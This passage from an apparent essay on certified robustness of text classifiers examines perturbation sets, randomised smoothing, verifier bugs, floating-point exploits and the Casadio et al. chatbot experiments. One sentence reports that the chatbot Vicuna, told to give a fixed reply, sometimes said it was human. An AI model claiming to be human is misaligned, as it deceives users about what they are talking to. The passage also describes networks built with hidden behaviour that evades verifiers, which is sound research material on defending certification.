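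Each step of interval arithmetic ignores how the quantities depend on each other. If a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. This extra width accumulates in a deep network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this approach gave no usable result on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

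Jia and colleagues reduced the slack through training. They penalised the worst loss that the intervals allow and adjusted the word vectors so that permitted substitutes fit more closely into a box. The perturbation set therefore helps shape both the model and the statement that someone later proves about it. A network trained for one table may be hard to certify over another.

Huang and colleagues wanted to cover sentences in which only a few symbols change. Their example, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 variants if up to three characters may be mistyped as neighbouring keys. A box around all these variants would also include sentences in which every character is wrong. They instead take the variants with a single change, move each one δ times as far from the original, where δ is the maximum number of changes, and use the region spanned by these points and the original.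 This region contains every variant with up to δ changes, because a variant with δ changes is the average of the δ moved points for those changes.

On the toy classifier with two changes allowed, the stretched region does worse than the box. Replacing "good" by "admirable" lowers the score by 0.5, which stretching turns into 1.0. The lower limit is then 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, which is not greater than 0, so the verifier returns "unknown" for the same six phrases that the intervals certified. On long sentences with few changes, the stretched region is tighter than the box. Both methods are sound, and they cannot contradict each other, because "unknown" is not a claim about the classifier. For a given set, the choice of method can affect whether someone obtains a certificate, but not whether the classifier is robust.

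### Randomised smoothing

The smoothed classifier of Ye and colleagues, which needs no intervals, uses two lists for each word. The first list contains the word's synonyms, which they define as words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own. These synonym lists make up the perturbation set. The second list contains up to 100 words, from which the classifier draws random replacements. BERT labels each resulting text, and each label counts as one vote.

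The proof rests on how far the sampling lists overlap. If the lists for "good" and "admirable" are nearly the same, then "good film" and "admirable film" produce nearly the same random phrases, and BERT's votes on them can't differ by much. Suppose that the list for "good" shares at least 95 of its 100 words with the list of each of its synonyms, and that for "film" the figure is 98. The share of votes for any label can then change by at most

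q = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069

If 90% of the votes on "good film" are positive and 10% negative, then on any permitted variant at least 83.1% are positive and at most 16.9% negative. In general, the classifier is robust if the winner's lead is greater than 2q, where q is the most that either share can shift. Here q is 0.069, so the lead of 0.80 exceeds 2q by 0.662.

Because the overlaps multiply, longer texts are harder to certify. Twenty words with an overlap of 95% each give a q of about 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the prediction. Words without listed synonyms don't raise q, since nobody may change them. Words from small clusters don't raise it either. Ye and colleagues build the sampling lists by following chains of synonyms, so if a chain leads to fewer than 100 words, all of these words share the same list and the overlap is complete.

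Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 5,000 random versions and subtract a margin for sampling error. With two labels and a 1% risk of error, the margin is

2 × √((ln 100 + ln 2) / 10,000) ≈ 0.046

so the example passes comfortably.

The 1% means that if an input fails the condition, sampling will produce a certificate in at most 1% of runs. This does not imply that a particular certificate has a 99% chance of being true. Ye and colleagues tested 1,250 film reviews, so the expected number of false certificates could be as high as about twelve.

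The result about overlapping lists is pure mathematics, but the number of random phrases that BERT labelled positive, say 4,500 of 5,000, comes from running a program. The certificate needs both, so the internal claim is partly statistical. Carnap's account allows this, since internal questions can have empirical answers. Broughton (2021) argues in *Carnapian frameworks* that Carnap's frameworks even contained a theory of confirmation, with rules that fix how strongly one sentence supports another on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1% describes the sampling procedure, not the support for a particular conclusion, so it is not a number on that scale.

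### Parameter or framework

A certificate's perturbation set is more like the interval in a claim about a function than like Carnap's Language II, relative to which a theorem is true. The function x² increases throughout the interval from 0 to 1 but not throughout the interval from −1 to 1, and this does not mean that there are two frameworks for calculus. The interval is a parameter, which one has to specify before the question has an answer. Once the parameter is specified, whether it is an interval or a perturbation set, the answer is true without qualification.

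The perturbation set seems to be a parameter in this sense. "The classifier is robust" is incomplete until the set is specified, whereas "The classifier gives the same label to all six of these phrases" is an ordinary mathematical truth that can be understood without Carnap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logician Greg Restall, who thinks that asking whether a principle of logic is "really valid" makes no more sense than asking whether a function is "really smooth" without saying more about smoothness. His comparison is controversial for logic, but it fits robustness well.

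A perturbation set is not a new framework in Carnap's sense, although it comes with a new general term and a new variable, his two steps in building one. He described those steps as a way to begin speaking about a new kind of entity, and the engineers' mathematics already included words, phrases, sets and numbers before anyone wrote a table. When Carnap revised his essay, he noted that he now used "framework" only for a system of linguistic expressions, and no longer for the system of entities they are about. The phrases in a perturbation set are linguistic expressions, but the proof is about them, so here they count as entities.

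A change of framework can also change what is provable, as when Language II defines notions that Language I cannot express. When the engineers change tables, what they can express and prove stays the same. They can prove in a single theorem that the classifier's label is constant over the six phrases but not over the twelve.

Scholars disagree about what Carnap meant by a framework, but a perturbation set is not a framework on any of the main proposals. Broughton holds that frameworks are constructed formal languages, each with a syntax, a semantics and a theory of confirmation. He attributes to Matti Eklund the view that they are natural languages such as English, and argues that this can't be right because Carnap constantly writes of constructing frameworks and laying down their rules, which nobody does for English. Carnap also calls some sentences of frameworks analytic, a term he elsewhere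 says doesn't properly apply to natural languages.

Eklund (2023), in *Carnapian Frameworks Revisited*, replies that he never held this view. He thinks frameworks are languages, or parts of languages, and that for his purposes it makes no difference whether they are natural or constructed. He accepts that, as Broughton's evidence shows, Carnap was most interested in constructed languages. Like Carnap, he used English examples because they are familiar. On this point the reply is convincing, since nothing in Eklund's account depends on the word "natural".

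Eklund and Broughton both reject a relativist reading of Carnap, on which whether there are numbers could itself vary from one framework to another. Eklund points out that a relativist would be expected to stress that such claims are true only relative to a framework, and that Carnap's essay never puts it this way. The only relativity left is the trivial fact that a string of words has to belong to some language before it can be true or false. So calling a certificate "true relative to its set" in any deeper sense goes beyond both Carnap and the mathematics.

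### Using a table to define "synonym"

A table can also fix the meaning of a word, which an interval does not normally do. Suppose each engineer defines "synonym" in their documentation as a word listed in their own table. The sentence "Replacing words of 'good film' by synonyms never changes the label" is then true in the first engineer's documentation and false in the colleague's, though the classifier is the same and neither has made a mistake.

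Carnap's account is useful here because the engineers have adopted different rules for "synonym", so the same sentence states different things. Eklund would call this relativity trivial, but it can still mislead a customer who reads both documents and assumes that the word means the same in each. Writing out the definition prevents the confusion. Once "synonyms" is replaced with "words in the first table" or "words in the second table", there are two different sentences, and the choice of table is an ordinary parameter again.

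Carnap thought that an explication (an exact replacement for a vague concept) is, strictly speaking, neither right nor wrong, only more or less satisfactory. The rule of Ye and colleagues, a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, can be read as an explication of "synonym", but it departs from the ordinary idea in at least one way. If "good" means the same as "fine", and "fine" the same as "decent", then "good" means the same as "decent". Similarity above a threshold does not carry over in this way, because small differences add up, so a chain of synonyms under the rule can end in a word that is not a synonym of the first. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* objects that the random replacements connect many unrelated words, and reports that accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as the method gained robustness.

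### Gödel's demand for a consistency proof

Kurt Gödel objected to Carnap's tolerance, arguing that a stipulated system of logic and mathematics might settle questions of fact. In an inconsistent system every sentence is provable, including factual ones. Gödel therefore argued that a system must be proved consistent before anyone can call it a mere convention. But by his own second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The proof needs a stronger system, whose consistency is then in question too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote this for a volume on Carnap but withdrew it after six drafts, and it appeared only in 1995.

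Steve Awodey and André Carus replied that Gödel asked for too much, because a stipulated system has to be consistent but not provably consistent. Carnap had proved the consistency of Language II, but said that this gave no absolute certainty because the proof used a richer language. If a contradiction turned up, people would have to change the postulates. Mathematicians treat set theory similarly. Some philosophers, including Michael Potter, still think that the principle of tolerance requires provable consistency, and that Gödel therefore refuted the principle.

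Choosing a perturbation set raises no such problem. A table of substitutes defines a finite set of phrases, and such a definition can't make consistent arithmetic inconsistent. Any hidden inconsistency lies in mathematics that both engineers share with everyone else. This is another reason to regard the set as a parameter.

Awodey and Carus's reply has a closer parallel in the verifier. A certificate is true only if the verifier made no error in this case, but no one needs to have proved that the verifier never makes errors.

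But the parallel is limited. Gödel's theorem restricts what a system can prove about itself, whereas people have proved verifiers sound with ordinary mathematics. A contradiction in classical logic makes every sentence provable, while a bug in a verifier may affect only one certificate in a thousand. And if a verifier wrongly certifies the set of twelve phrases, changing a postulate can't correct the error, because "decent film" scores −0.4 whatever anyone decides.

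### Errors in verifiers

Errors in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the right answers to most test problems. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses test problems whose answers are known from how they are built. These tests exposed several numerical tolerance issues and a programming bug in popular verifiers.

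Tolerances can even make it unclear which question a verifier has answered. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier editions of their competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits. Suppose the inputs range from 0 to 1 and the network changes its label at 1.00005. One verifier proves that no input in the range changes the label. Another returns the counterexample 1.00006, which is within a tolerance of 0.0001. In principle, the organisers could have had to accept both answers as correct.

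The case has the same structure as the dispute over "decent". The two verifiers' results were about different sets, and the relaxed limits had changed the set without anyone announcing it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly. A small tolerance remains for the network's output. A verifier whose counterexample passes only with this tolerance gets full points, but the result does not count against a verifier that proved the opposite.

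A false claim of robustness is harder to expose than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the label. But if a verifier wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, showing the error requires finding one, and the search may fail.

### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy is for the verifier to output its reasoning with its result. For the shorter table, the reasoning could be "The lowest score in the first position is 1.5, the lowest in the second is 0, and 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5." Someone who doubts the verifier can check these numbers against the five entries and redo the sum without knowing how the verifier found the numbers.

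*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) recommends that verifiers produce proofs for a separate program to check. Verifiers are complex programs, tuned for speed, and proving them correct is usually infeasible. A program that only checks proofs can be much simpler, so people can prove the checker correct instead. Marabou, an established verifier, already produces proofs for several types of network. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for such proofs that has been proved correct.

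The proofs can be very large. Verifiers record many intermediate results in case they need them later, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove those that the final proof doesn't use. Some verifiers first replace the network by a simpler one that allows at least as many outputs. For these verifiers, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the proof into two parts, one showing that the simpler network is robust and the other showing that whatever holds for the simpler network also holds for the original.

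Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for robustness claims as a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, accepting a certificate usually means trusting a large program. Statistical certificates are further behind. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack proofs that a separate program could check. For Ye and colleagues' certificates, a checker could confirm the overlaps and the arithmetic, but we would still have to trust that the 5,000 phrases were a fair random sample.

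Checked proofs bring certification closer to what Gödel asked of Carnap, and here, unlike in Carnap's case, the demand can largely be met. We still have to trust the checker, the proof assistant used to prove it correct, and the computer that runs both. Relying on a verifier tuned for speed would mean trusting more things, and more complicated ones.

### The function and the program that runs

Even a perfect proof is about a mathematical function, but a customer uses a program, which can give different results. Suppose the programmer of the toy classifier adds 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion, to the word scores, subtracts it again, and then subtracts 1. In exact arithmetic, adding and subtracting 2⁵⁴ changes nothing. But in double precision, the standard 64-bit format for numbers, the representable values just above 2⁵⁴ are 4 apart, so the computer rounds each sum to a multiple of 4. The 1.5 for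 "admirable" is rounded down to 0, and "admirable film" scores −1. The 2.5 for "excellent" is rounded up to 4, and "excellent film" scores 3. The six phrases no longer share a label, although the proof about the function still holds.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding can cause verifiers to give wrong results in practice. They found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness results, and built networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

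Szász and colleagues explain why making the verifier compute more precisely does not help. The verifier would describe the exact function more faithfully, but the customer would still be running something else. The result can also depend on the order of operations. If the program in the example subtracts 2⁵⁴ before it adds the word scores, all six phrases are positive again, and on parallel hardware the order may vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular order or precision triggers, and every verifier they tested missed it.

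In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much this matters for image classifiers. The certifier he tested was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, so its own calculations involved no rounding, but it still issued false certificates. For normally trained networks, he found these only for changes to the image of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. He found none among the test images at the sizes of change for which people actually certify these models.

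He then altered a network that reads handwritten digits, much as in the toy example, by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the next step. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but Murray showed that 24 of these certificates were false by finding a permitted change that altered the label. Two other networks, altered in the same way, had 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimum figures, since his search may have missed some.

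Murray also offers a certifier that allows for rounding. It calculates how far the rounded output could differ from the exact one anywhere in the perturbation set, and certifies an input only if the winning label's lead also exceeds that amount. He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that he did not verify. Similarly, *TorchLean* (2026), a system for defining and verifying neural networks in the proof language Lean, checks external certificates but does not treat the fast routines that do the calculations as verified code.

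Murray's theory assumes that hardware follows the usual standard for rounding. He extends it to systems that replace very small numbers with zero, but finding out which kind of system a customer has requires observation, as does Carnap's question about the piece of paper on the desk. The claim that the function gives these six phrases the same label follows from the scores and the table. Whether the program on this server does so also depends on the chip, the software version and the order of operations, so an update could change the result.

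The customer could run the program on each of six phrases but not on each of 95 trillion, so for the larger set the claim about the program has to rest on the proof and on evidence that the program stays close enough to the function. Murray's measurements suggest that rounding will rarely matter for a model the customer has trained in the ordinary way. They are much less reassuring about a model from a supplier who may have chosen its weights to deceive the certifier.

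## Experiments that vary the perturbation set

A proof can establish that a classifier gives the same label to every member of a set, but it takes an experiment to find out how many of the sentences people write belong to that set. Researchers can also keep the classifier fixed, change the set, and count how many certificates they still obtain. Casadio and colleagues ran both experiments, and they say that no earlier paper on text had reported how many unseen sentences its sets contain. Papers usually report one percentage for one set and compare it with percentages from papers that used other sets.

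### Published certificates cover different sets

The first statistical certificates for text covered only word replacement. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) added reordering, insertion and deletion. They measure each kind of change differently, for example by counting the missing words for a deletion and by the distance between the old and new words' vectors for a substitution. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over several attacks, three datasets and two models, so the figure does not describe any one perturbation set. They describe deletion as the removal of unimportant words, but their formal definition allows an attacker to remove words at any position, which makes "the film was good" a variant of "the film was not good".

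The certificates of Wang and colleagues cover any change to at most d tokens, and a text's certified radius is the largest d that the method can certify for it. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 1.58 for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These radii apply to shortened texts, because the method first has a language model rank the words by importance and drops the less important ones. A change to the full text could also alter which words are kept, so a radius of 3 for the shortened text doesn't guarantee that three changes to the original are harmless.

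The mathematics problems show that a larger radius is not always better. Suppose a problem says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more. A certificate with d = 1 guarantees that the model will still answer 7 when "9" replaces "4", although the correct answer is then 12. The same kind of guarantee is usually desirable for news items, because changing one word rarely alters the topic.

The radii also depend on an approximation. The method is a form of randomised smoothing in which each random version of the text keeps some of the original words and replaces the rest. If an attacker changes d words, a label's share of the votes can shift by at most γΔ, where Δ is the chance that the kept words include a changed one and γ is the worst-case chance that the label then differs. Setting γ to 1 would be safe, but Wang and colleagues set it to the winning label's share of the votes, assuming that two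 events are approximately independent.

If each random version of a ten-word text keeps two words, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word and 0.38 for two. A label that wins by 85% to 15% has a lead of 0.70, which must exceed 2γΔ for the certificate to hold. For two changed words, that threshold is 0.76 with γ = 1 and 0.64 with γ = 0.85, so the approximation raises the radius from one word to two.

The nearest-neighbour rule of Bouri and colleagues permits eight neighbours for each word, within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. They present their 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset as certified robust accuracy, but their results table lists it as accuracy under attack. They ran an attack program called PSO on 1,000 texts that the model had labelled correctly, and 90.7% kept their label. The model labels only 63.3% of unaltered Yahoo texts correctly, so the figure corresponds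 to about 57% of all texts. The rival methods' scores under attack are all lower than their ordinary accuracy, as they would be if they were calculated over all texts. Part of the reported 23.4-point lead may therefore come from a different denominator.

PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, rather than from the GloVe neighbours. The two other attacks in the paper use WordNet and another collection of vectors. The experiments therefore use three perturbation sets that differ from the one in the theorem, which is easy to overlook because they all count as synonym substitution.

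| Method | Permitted changes | Reported figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Replaced, reordered, inserted or deleted words, within a limit for each | 81.7% | Average certified accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Any change to d tokens of a shortened text | 3.51 tokens (news) | Average certified radius |
| Bouri and colleagues | Any number of words, each to one of eight near neighbours | 90.7% (Yahoo) | Correctly labelled texts that survived an attack |

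Even if all three had reported the same kind of figure, nobody could rank them by it, because the second and third sets each contain texts that the other does not. The third includes a text with every word replaced by a near neighbour, which the second excludes unless the text is very short, while only the second includes a text with a single unrelated word in it. A fair comparison has to run different methods on the same set, or the same method on different sets.

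### Two collections of questions

Casadio and colleagues ran such a comparison on two tasks in which a chatbot's mistake could cause harm. The first is to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to disclose. The R-U-A-Robot dataset for this task contains 6,800 English sentences, with 2,720 labelled as such questions, 3,400 as something else and 680 as ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues moved the ambiguous sentences into the first class as a precaution, which gave two classes of 3,400.

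The second task is to recognise requests for medical advice, which a chatbot should perhaps decline to answer. The dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others, collected from Reddit.

The classifier is meant to intercept these questions before they reach a chatbot and send them to a system with fixed replies. The researchers also tried instructing an open-source chatbot, Vicuna, to give a fixed reply to them. Vicuna did so unreliably, and in at least five cases it said it was human. Their small trained classifier, which receives each sentence as a list of thirty numbers, correctly labelled 93.57% of the robot test sentences and 94.49% of the medical ones.

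The perturbation sets are regions in this space of thirty numbers. The simplest is a cube around the vector of one sentence. The small cubes extend 0.005 from the sentence in each direction, so each side is 0.01 long and the volume is 0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰. The large cubes extend ten times as far and have a volume of 10⁻³⁰. The opposite extreme is a single box around all the sentences of the class, which the researchers trimmed until it contained no sentences of the other class.

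The remaining regions start from altered sentences. A program misspells, repeats, deletes or reorders words, or changes the tense of a verb. For the medical queries, the researchers also used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites whole sentences. As in the safeNLP problems, the region is a box around the vectors of a sentence and its variants. The researchers first rotate the vectors so that the box fits more tightly. For example, one box encloses the seven vectors for "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six variants.

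One of the six variants is "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" Inserting "not" doesn't change the label here, because the classifier only has to detect that someone is asking about the chatbot's identity, and both sentences ask about it. In a film review, the same insertion would usually reverse the label. Casadio and colleagues say they did not negate medical queries, since "no pain when straightening knee" may not be a medical complaint. However, a footnote lists negation among the changes for both datasets.

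### Small cubes, large cubes and fitted boxes

Casadio and colleagues report two percentages for each type of region. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalisability is the share of newly generated variants whose vectors fall inside at least one region. They ran an incomplete verifier, ERAN, and a complete one, Marabou. The figures below are for a classifier without special training.

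| Dataset and regions | Verifiability, ERAN | Verifiability, Marabou | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, small cubes | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% (10 of 11,209) |
| Medical, large cubes | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% (3,194) |
| Medical, boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% (3,222) |
| Medical, one trimmed box | 0% | not reported | 37.13% (4,162) |
| Robot, small cubes | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% (2,821 of 144,500) |
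| Robot, large cubes | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% (55,592) |
| Robot, boxes around word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% (68,882) |
| Robot, one trimmed box | 0% | not reported | 50.91% (73,561) |

(The running text of the paper gives 99.60% for the small medical cubes, which the tables list for a specially trained classifier.)

ERAN certified nearly all of the 989 small medical cubes, but only ten of the 11,209 new variants fell inside any of these cubes. The certificates are true, but apart from the original queries they cover almost nothing that a user would type. Casadio and colleagues call such results mathematically sound but pragmatically useless.

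They describe the relation between the two percentages as a trade-off. For cubes of different sizes, its direction follows from the geometry. Each small cube lies inside a large one, so enlarging the cubes can only add variants and reduce the number of robust regions. The experiment showed how steep the trade-off is. On medical queries, cubes ten times as wide contained about 320 times as many variants, but ERAN could certify only a twentieth of these larger cubes.

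The boxes around rewritten queries differ from the cubes in shape as well as size, so logic alone doesn't determine how they compare. On medical queries, the boxes contain only 28 more variants than the large cubes, but ERAN certifies ten times as many boxes. Their average volume is about 200 times that of a large cube, so smaller size can't explain the improvement. The boxes are wide in the directions in which rewriting moves a sentence and narrow in the others, while a cube extends equally far in every direction, including many that no rewriting takes. On the robot questions, the boxes contain 13,290 more variants than the large cubes, but ERAN could certify hardly any of the boxes.

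These figures answer the question of which regions to use, on the factual reading described earlier, and that answer is a matter of degree and depends on the purpose. Someone who wants guarantees for rewritten medical queries has a good reason to prefer the fitted boxes to the large cubes, because the boxes do at least as well on both measures. The 11,199 variants outside the small cubes don't make the certificates over those cubes false, because the certificates apply only inside them. The figures also don't settle whether to use the small cubes or the boxes, since each does better on one measure.

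Generalisability also depends on which sentences are used to measure it. Casadio and colleagues generated the new variants with the same kinds of program that they used to build the fitted boxes, including word-level changes for robot questions and Polyjuice for medical queries. They drew fresh samples, so the test is not trivial, but it favours boxes fitted to these programs' output. Rewordings written by patients could give a different percentage for the same boxes. Calling 28.74% the share of "semantically similar" sentences that the boxes cover would again describe a formally defined set, this time the test set, as if it were defined by meaning.

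In these tables, generalisability counts a variant if it falls inside any region, whether or not the verifier certified that region, so it also doesn't measure the share of variants that come with a guarantee. The single trimmed box around the robot questions has the highest generalisability, but there is no record of either verifier certifying it.

### The effect of the verifier, the training and the encoder

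The sentence "half of the medical boxes are verifiable" leaves out several things on which the number depends. Casadio and colleagues took one specially trained classifier and the same Polyjuice rewrites of the medical queries, and ran four verifiers:

| Verifier | Shape of region | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
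| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

A zonotope is a shape with slanted sides that can fit a cloud of points more closely than a box. On the rotated boxes alone, the result ranges from 29.10% to 88.41%, although the classifier and the regions stay the same. With unlimited time, Marabou and α,β-CROWN should agree on every region, so the six-point gap between them presumably comes from queries that one of them could not finish. Verifiability is therefore the share of regions that a particular program proved robust, which is only a lower limit on the share that are robust.

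The training method affects verifiability as much as the verifier does. Adding altered sentences to the training data lowered verifiability on the Polyjuice boxes, measured with Marabou, from 61.57% to 38.22%. Searching each box during training for the point that the classifier handles worst, and correcting the classifier there, instead raised verifiability to 82.24%, while ordinary test accuracy fell by only one point, to 93.49%. For the robot questions and the word-level boxes, the same method raised verifiability from 11.69% to 45.12%. No training method helped with the very large regions, and ERAN could never certify more than 6% of them.

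The advantage of the fitted boxes over the large cubes shrinks as the tools improve. On medical queries, it is tenfold with ERAN and the plain classifier (50.09% against 5.00%), but narrows to 61.57% against 37.96% with Marabou, and to 82.24% against 62.57% after training a classifier on each shape. The fitted boxes stay ahead, but an engineer who read only the first pair would greatly overestimate how much the choice of shape matters with a better verifier.

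A second round of experiments varied the encoder, the model that converts sentences into vectors. The researchers combined spelling mistakes and word-level changes with paraphrases by Vicuna, up to sixteen variants per sentence, and again drew boxes around them. For the trained classifiers, Marabou certified over 70% of the medical boxes with an encoder of 22 million parameters, but at most 24.92% with one of 2.7 billion. The larger encoders spread the variants more widely, and their boxes are at least 10⁵² times as large by volume. Changing only the encoder, while keeping the same rewordings, can therefore give the verifier a very different problem.

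Training on the boxes also changes how the classifier treats sentences that no certificate covers. With the small encoder, the plain classifier recognised 71.86% of the altered robot test questions it should have caught, and the one trained on the boxes recognised 94.66%. Training on the boxes also led to more false alarms, and on unaltered test sentences the share of alarms that were correct fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. This might be acceptable to a company that must never miss a question about identity, but not to one that wants a chatbot people enjoy using.

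### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent. The encoder turns every sentence into a point, but most points don't come from any sentence. Nobody has a method for turning a point back into words, so we can't list the sentences that fall inside a region, only test whether a given sentence does.

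Together, the word-level boxes for the robot questions take up about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box that encloses all the sentences in the dataset. They still contain 47.67% of the new variants, because small rewordings land close to the original. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how many sentences a region holds, and most of the proof effort goes into points that no user could produce.

A substitution table is easier to judge than a box, because anyone who reads English can look at the entry for "good" and object to "decent". A box strictly satisfies Carnap's demand for clearly stated rules, since its sixty limits determine exactly what belongs to it. But nobody can tell from those limits which questions the chatbot will recognise, so people have to judge the box by sampling sentences and checking which ones fall inside it.

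The gap also arises when the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. In the paper's example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If the new sentence's vector lies inside a certified box, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it as a question about identity.

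### Certified regions that contain the wrong sentences

Experiments can show that a formally verified region contains sentences of the wrong class, which Casadio and colleagues call seemingly paradoxical. The two results are consistent because only the experiment compares the classifier's label with the one a person would give. The proof establishes that the classifier gives every sentence in the region the same label, so it guarantees that any sentence of the wrong class is misclassified.

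They propose a third measure, embedding error, which is the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class. To estimate it, they generated variants of sentences from the other class and checked whether any fell inside a region. On the robot questions they used 40,270 variants, and the worst result was 3 regions out of 3,400, or 0.09%. On the medical queries they used 12,709 variants and found none inside a region. Five of the fourteen combinations of dataset, encoder and training in their table had an error above zero.

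The percentage is reassuring, but its denominator of 3,400 seems too large. The counts change when the researchers retrain the classifier without changing the boxes, so they appear to include only boxes that Marabou certified. In the worst case, Marabou certified 21.89% of the boxes, or about 744, and three out of 744 is 0.4%. The zero for medical queries doesn't prove that the boxes contain no wrong sentences, just as a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

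One sentence that wrongly fell inside the robot boxes was "You a chump", which the program had produced from "Are you a chump?", a question that resembles "Are you a robot?" This mistake does little harm, because the chatbot would only disclose unnecessarily that it is a machine. Casadio and colleagues point out that the same kind of error would be serious if someone certified a region as containing only harmless questions and a dangerous one fell inside. The two regions could have the same geometry and differ only in how the certificate is used.

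Embedding error also does not count the paper's own example, the question about taking pleasure in conversation, because that question began as a paraphrase of a question about identity and the measure counts only variants of sentences from the other class. The researchers draw the box around the paraphrases, so it also contains any that have lost their original meaning, and somebody has to read the paraphrases to detect those.

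Two annotators therefore read 290 pairs of original and altered sentences and judged whether the original label still applied. For the spelling and word-level changes to robot questions, they accepted the label in 88% and 85% of cases. For Vicuna's paraphrases of the same questions, they accepted it in 78% and 70% of cases and called it incorrect in 20% and 24%. If each paraphrase independently had a 20% chance of losing its label, a box drawn around four of them would contain at least one sentence that had lost its label 59% of the time. Real failures are probably not independent, because some questions are harder to rephrase than others, but the risk is clearly far higher than 0.09%.

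The researchers tried to remove bad paraphrases automatically by discarding every variant whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's. With the small encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions. Verifiability rose from 15.92% to 21.89%, and the share of new variants inside certified boxes rose from 19.00% to 21.65%. The number of boxes with an intruder also rose, from one to three. The filter relies on the encoder whose ability to represent meaning is in doubt, so it misses any bad paraphrase that the encoder places close to the original.

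Some paraphrases kept the topic but were not sentences a patient would type. For example, Vicuna rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" Including such a sentence doesn't make a certificate false either, but it stretches the box towards a point that hardly matters in practice, so the verifier has to prove robustness over a larger region.

The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. Each accepted at least 70% of every kind of alteration, but their agreement on individual pairs was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, since it is unclear which questions call for disclosure. Someone who asks a chatbot about its favourite food may be making conversation or trying to find out whether it eats.

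## Human judgements of the permitted changes

Some certificates rely on human judgements collected in earlier work. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) presented a program that attacks classifiers by swapping words. They reported that people still labelled the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Jia and colleagues adopted the program's main rule, which permits replacing a word with any of its eight nearest neighbours within a set distance, and cited those judgements to support it.

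The certificates also cover the output of a slightly different rule from the one whose output the readers judged. The attack swaps one word at a time and works out the next options from the current text, so it is hard to say in advance which texts it can reach. A certificate needs a set of texts that can be specified, so the rule was changed.

Nearly all later rating studies also concern attacks, so their raters see texts that a program selected because they fooled a classifier. If the meaning has changed in 30% of these texts, the rate in the whole perturbation set may still be different. But a certificate covers every member of its set, so a single member with a changed meaning refutes the claim that they all mean the same.

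### Ratings of meaning, label and grammar

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who designed the widely used attack TextFooler, said in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that it preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested this claim and also tested the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They drew 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and paid ten crowd workers to judge each one. The workers saw both texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

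TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older attack 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues used an automatic grammar checker, which found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the older attack's.

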